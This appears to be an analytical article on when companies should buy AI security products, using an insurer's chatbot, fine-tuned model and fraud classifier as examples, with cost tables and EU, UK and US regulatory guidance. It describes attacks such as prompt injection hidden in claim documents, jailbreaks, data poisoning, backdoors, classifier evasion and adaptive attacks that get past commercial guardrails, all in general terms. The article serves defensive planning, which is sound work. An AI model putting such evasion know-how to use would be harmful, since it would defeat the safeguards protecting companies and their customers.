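A team that opens a chatbot to the public has a fairly good reason to buy a security product, because guardrails stop many common attacks on language models. Training a custom classifier or offering one through a public API is usually not reason enough, because few products make custom classifiers harder to fool. In either case, a team can often reduce the risk for less money by limiting who can reach the model and what happens when it gives a wrong answer.

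### Four assumptions behind the rule

The rule depends on four assumptions: custom training and public access expose a model to more attacks, the team lacks the skill to defend it, a product would reduce the risk, and the product would cost less than the alternatives.

A public API increases exposure because strangers can send the model whatever they like. Custom training also increases exposure, because it adds the risk of poisoning and the model may memorise private records, but it doesn't let outsiders query the model.

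Keeping a model internal doesn't necessarily keep attackers away from it. According to Anton Abaya, a consultant, the guidance NIST is writing on predictive models will cover a company that uses a model on its own servers to sort job applicants' CVs. Applicants can't query this model at will, but they each write a CV that it will process. A team should therefore ask who can influence the model's inputs and who can see its outputs, whether or not the model has an API.

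The interviews showed that in-house teams largely lack the skill to build their own defences, but choosing and running a product also takes skill. Someone has to set its thresholds, respond to its alerts and judge whether the vendor's tests resemble the company's own traffic. The European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) requires companies to train their staff in AI security and to vet any outside provider. Buying still reduces the skill a team needs, because it can probably learn to run a good trial much sooner than it could learn to build a guardrail.

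Whether a product lowers the risk depends on the model and the attacker. A good guardrail stops most casual attacks on a chatbot, but researchers got past the commercial guardrails they tested with adaptive attacks. The same guardrail would not protect the insurer's fraud classifier, which reads repair costs and dates.

The cheapest alternative to buying a product is usually to change the system, for example by removing a tool from an agent or hiding a score. Products look cheap compared with a team of specialists, which one interviewee thought would cost millions of dollars a year, but few companies are choosing between those two options.

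### Internal use of a hosted model

Suppose the insurer's staff use a commercial language model to summarise claims and draft emails. The provider trained the model and has to deal with any poisoning, and outsiders can't query the insurer's assistant. The new risks are that a claimant could hide a prompt injection in a document and that staff could send confidential records to the provider.

The insurer can limit the first risk by letting the assistant read and draft but not send or pay. It can handle the second through its contract and account settings, by limiting how long the provider keeps the data and what it may do with them.

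With those limits in place, a product adds little. A guardrail becomes more useful if the assistant has to act on strangers' documents without approval, for example by booking repairs. Even then, the insurer should first try the model provider's own filter or a free guardrail. A large company with hundreds of AI applications might have a better reason to pay for a tool that finds and lists them, since it can't restrict an application it doesn't know about.

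### A custom model trained on outside data but used internally

If the insurer fine-tunes its own model on customers' claims and a contractor's labels, the new risks are poisoned data and malicious code in downloaded files. The model could also repeat one customer's medical details to an employee who has no right to see them.

Ordinary security covers much of this. The insurer can sign its models, store them in a file format that can't hold code, restrict who edits the training data and leave out sensitive records the model doesn't need. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, so it recommends recording the source of each item and when they obtained it.

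A guardrail is a poor fit for this case because, although it might block an obviously harmful output, it wouldn't detect that a backdoor had made a summary leave out a warning sign. A scanner for model files could be worth its price to a company that downloads dozens of models a month, because it automates a repetitive check. The insurer downloads perhaps one base model a year, so an engineer can convert the file and read any accompanying scripts by hand. Some scanners also check for backdoors but can miss them.

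### A public API to a hosted model

Now suppose the insurer puts a chatbot built on a commercial model on its website and lets other companies' software query it. Anyone can try to jailbreak it, run up the insurer's bill or try to reach other customers' records through the chatbot's tools. Copying the model would mainly hurt its provider, but an attacker might extract the instructions the insurer gave the chatbot.

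The insurer can require a login, limit queries and set a spending cap. The program that fetches customer records should do its own login check, so that an attacker can't get someone else's file by prompting the chatbot to request it. These are ordinary software controls. ETSI requires any developer that offers an API to outsiders to protect it against attacks, and gives rate limits as its example.

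The remaining risk is mostly that the chatbot might insult a customer, promise a refund that the insurer doesn't offer or give dangerous advice. A commercial guardrail is most worth buying in this situation, because the attacks resemble those on the vendor's other customers. An automated red-teaming tool may also help if the team changes its prompts every week and wants to rerun its tests after each change.

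But a guardrail is only worth buying if it improves on the safeguards the insurer already gets from the model provider. If the chatbot only answers questions about opening hours and has no tools, those safeguards are probably enough, because the worst result of a jailbreak may be an embarrassing screenshot.

### A public API to a custom model that decides on money, safety or access

The fraud classifier that repair shops can query is exposed to the most kinds of attack: evasion, copying, membership inference and, if the insurer retrains it on new claims, poisoning. Each successful evasion also earns the attacker money directly, unlike most jailbreaks.

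This is the case where protection matters most and products fit worst, since a general filter can't recognise a cleverly altered claim.

Redesigning the process can achieve more. The insurer could stop showing scores to repair shops, delay its decisions so that a shop can't quickly test one change after another, and have an employee approve large payments. It could also audit a random 5% of the claims that the classifier passes. A fraudster who gets 20 false claims past the classifier would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of having at least one audited. If the auditor can spot a false claim, they don't need to know how it got past the classifier, so the audit works equally well against new methods of attack.

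Expert testers could help by searching for evasions that obey the rules of real claims, and a monitoring product could help by linking accounts that seem to be working together to copy the classifier. If the custom model is a fine-tuned language model, a guardrail can filter its text as it would for a hosted model.

Controlling access requires different products. A product that checks whether video comes from a live camera directly addresses attacks like the Chinese tax fraud, though it doesn't make the face recognition model more robust. If a model's error could injure someone and the company can't add an independent check, the company needs specialists to work on the model itself, and may have to conclude that the model is unsuitable for the job.

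### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose a product costs $180,000 a year in total and a serious incident costs $2 million. All figures in this calculation are invented. The yearly saving is the number of incidents expected each year without the product, multiplied by the share it prevents and the cost of each incident.

| Incidents a year without the product | Share prevented | Yearly saving | Result after paying for the product |
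|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | $160,000 | Loses $20,000 |
| 0.5 | 40% | $400,000 | Gains $220,000 |
| 0.5 | 10% | $100,000 | Loses $80,000 |

The last row shows what happens if attackers adapt to the product. Retries alone could cause the drop from 40% to 10%. As a rough guide, a guardrail that detects each attempt independently with 95% probability has a 40% chance of catching all of an attacker's attempts if there are 18, and only a 10% chance if there are 45. A buyer therefore can't use a vendor's detection rate as the share of incidents prevented.

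The hardest number to estimate is how often incidents would happen without the product. Published surveys disagree too widely to help, so it is easier to start from the break-even point. The product breaks even when it prevents 0.09 incidents a year ($180,000 divided by $2 million). If it prevents 40% of incidents, the company would have to suffer at least one every 4.4 years without it for the purchase to pay for itself. If it prevents 10%, the company would have to suffer nearly one a year. A team may be able to judge whether those rates are plausible for its own model, even if it can't estimate the exact rate.

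The cost of a product must include the harmless requests it blocks. Suppose the $180,000 consists of a $60,000 licence, $20,000 of an engineer's time and $100,000 for false positives. The last figure could come from two million harmless requests a year, a 1% false positive rate, and $5 in staff time and lost business for each blocked request. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would cut the total to $90,000, and the product would then pay for itself in all three rows, although by only $10,000 in the last. A buyer might therefore gain more from a lower false positive rate than from better detection.

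A company that couldn't survive a $2 million loss may reasonably pay more for a product than it saves on average. But unlike insurance, the product doesn't cover the losses that still happen. If incidents happen independently at an average rate of 0.5 a year, the company has about a 39% chance of at least one in any year. Preventing 40% of them reduces that chance to about 26%, so the company still needs a plan for surviving an incident.

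### Buying compared with the alternatives

At 0.5 incidents a year, the expected loss is $1 million, so a measure that costs $10,000 has to prevent 1% of incidents to pay for itself. The table shows this calculation for five options, again with invented costs.

| Option | Yearly cost | Share it must prevent at 0.5 incidents a year | Share it must prevent at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the product | $180,000 | 18% | 45% |
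| Hire one specialist | $250,000 | 25% | 62.5% |
| Pay for one expert test | $60,000 | 6% | 15% |
| Install and maintain free tools | $40,000 | 4% | 10% |
| Close the public API | $30,000 in lost convenience | 3% | 7.5% |

Hiring makes more sense as the number of models grows. One specialist who looks after five exposed models costs $50,000 per model, and can work on an unusual classifier that no product covers. The same person would not be worth the cost for a company with one low-risk chatbot. A company that relies on a single specialist loses most of its knowledge about defending models if that person leaves.

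An expert test is good value for a custom model that rarely changes, if the company has the time and money to fix what the testers find. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. A team that releases four major updates a year would pay $240,000 for four full tests, more than the product costs. It might do better to use an automated tool for routine checks and pay for an expert test once a year.

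Free guardrails suit a team with an engineer who can install them and keep them up to date, but a team without one has a good reason to pay someone else to run its guardrails.

Many teams overlook the option of closing the API. If repair shops use the insurer's API mainly to save a few phone calls, closing it may cost less than any serious attempt to defend it. Closing it stops only attacks that depend on querying the model, and a shop can still submit a false claim on paper. But a fraudster who can't test a claim first has to guess whether it will get through. It may be enough to restrict access, for example to the 50 shops that send the most claims.

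The order in which a company adopts these measures also matters. If the insurer spends $50,000 a year on audits and smaller payment limits, and this halves the number of incidents from 0.5 to 0.25 a year, it saves $500,000. If it then adds a product that prevents 40% of the remaining incidents, it saves another $200,000, only $20,000 more than the product costs. In practice the second saving would probably be smaller, because the product would often stop the same incidents as the audits and limits. A company that buys the product first may see a large benefit and never find out that the cheaper change would have achieved most of it.

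### What to demand in a trial

A buyer should decide what counts as a pass before the trial begins, or a good salesperson may persuade the buyer that the results were good enough. The break-even calculation gives one minimum threshold. If a product must prevent 18% of incidents to break even, it should stop more than 18% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

To measure this, the buyer should have skilled testers attack the whole application with and without the product. The testers should know how the product works, learn from its refusals and have a budget in proportion to what a real attacker could gain. ETSI recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the system. Suppose the testers achieve their goal in 12 of 20 scenarios without the product and in 9 with it. That is a quarter fewer successful attacks, which would be enough at 0.5 incidents a year. But a difference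 of three scenarios could easily be luck, so the buyer would need to test more scenarios before signing a long contract.

The buyer should measure the false positive rate on its own traffic. The product can run for a few weeks, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything, and staff can then check whether the flagged requests were harmless. If the product flags none of 3,000 harmless requests, the buyer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. The buyer should also run the model provider's own filter and a free guardrail on the same requests, since only the improvement over those is worth paying for.

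Small delays can add up. If an agent makes 20 tool calls in a task and the product takes 0.15 seconds to check each one, the user waits three seconds longer. The buyer should also find out how long the slowest 1% of checks take and what the application does when the product is unavailable. It might let everything through, which an attacker could exploit, or block everything, which would shut down the service.

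A guardrail that runs on the vendor's servers receives every request, including customers' claims, which could then leak from the vendor as well as the insurer. The contract should state where the vendor stores the data, when it deletes them, whether it may train on them and what happens to them if another company buys the vendor. If the vendor uses customers' traffic to improve its classifiers, as NeuralTrust does, the insurer needs to know before sending anyone's medical details. Running the product on the insurer's own servers would avoid much of the problem.

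Software contracts sometimes forbid customers from attacking a product or publishing test results, so the buyer should get written permission for both. If the vendor won't allow publication, the buyer should insist on being able to show the results to its auditors, regulators and business customers. Publishing the results would help other buyers but might also help attackers, so the buyer could publish the attacks' success rates and give the working attacks only to the vendor.

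Finally, the contract should let the buyer repeat the tests after a major update and cancel if the product no longer passes. A vendor may change its filter many times a year, and an update that catches new attacks could also block more harmless requests.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the legal duty most relevant to this choice, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Such systems include those used in credit assessment, employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* confirms that both dates apply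 to this article.

The duty depends on what a system is for, not on how exposed it is. A model that sorts CVs on a company's own servers could be high-risk, while a public chatbot that answers questions about car insurance probably isn't. The insurer's fraud classifier is probably outside the high-risk list too, because the list covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. A lawyer should check the exact use, because a small change, such as using the fraud score to set health insurance premiums, could put the model on the list.

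*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The technical measures that protect them must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, these must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article doesn't set a minimum score or require any particular defence.

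In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude that the law doesn't require a system to resist every attack. The remaining risk has to be acceptable, and the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, is responsible for ensuring that it is. Buying a guardrail doesn't transfer that responsibility to the vendor.

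*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), from the European Commission's research centre, similarly argues that the draft law's cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole system, so a company can make up for a weak model with measures elsewhere. Human approval of large payments could therefore count towards compliance as much as a purchased filter. But the report also warns that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use new AI techniques. In that case the company would have to choose a different design, since no product could make the system compliant.

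Companies will eventually have a cybersecurity standard to follow. A high-risk system that meets the EU's official "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. Only one such standard, on quality management, has appeared so far, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The cybersecurity standard is still a draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which the two European standards bodies sent out for comment in May 2026. The standard will include criteria for judging whether a technical solution is adequate, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*.

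A product could do only a small part of the work listed in the draft's table of contents. The draft covers five kinds of problem: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. Each has sections on preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling, making 25 in all. A guardrail might help with about four of these, the sections on preventing and detecting evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The company would also have to identify its own risks, choose assumptions about what an attacker knows, set acceptance criteria, test the system and document the results. A product's test reports could form part of that documentation, but a vendor can't supply all of it.

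### UK and US guidance

The UK's code for securing AI is voluntary. The government published it on 31 January 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes new AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and implementation guide* (2025). It became the basis for the standard that ETSI adopted in December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised in its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* to update the code to match the standard, and techUK expected the update soon (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026).

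ETSI's standard tells companies to choose controls by weighing factors including cost and how much risk they will accept, but it doesn't recommend any product. It also states that AI systems will remain at higher risk even after a company has applied controls. A company could therefore follow the standard without buying a product, as long as it assessed the risk and wrote down its reasons. Buying a guardrail would not remove the need for that assessment. Following the standard also doesn't give a company the AI Act's presumption of compliance, because the ETSI standard isn't one of the harmonised standards.

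NIST's most relevant guidance is unfinished. The *Cyber SI Profile* will apply the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI, which US agencies now have to call "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Comments on the preliminary draft closed in January 2026, and NIST is still reviewing them. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to five uses, including language-model assistants, agents and predictive models. The part on predictive models would fit the insurer's classifier most closely, and NIST (2026) released an outline of it for discussion in January.

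Private companies do not have to follow any of this guidance, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to use the profile to judge whether a company's security was reasonable. If so, a record of who assessed the model, what they found and why they chose certain controls would probably be better evidence than proof that the company bought a product.

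NIST also plans to update its incident-response advice. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop on the subject asked for clear responsibilities between companies and their vendors. A buyer can settle these in the contract without waiting for NIST. If a fraudster gets past a monitoring product on a Saturday night, the insurer needs to know who will notice, how quickly the vendor must hand over its logs, and which employee may shut down the API.
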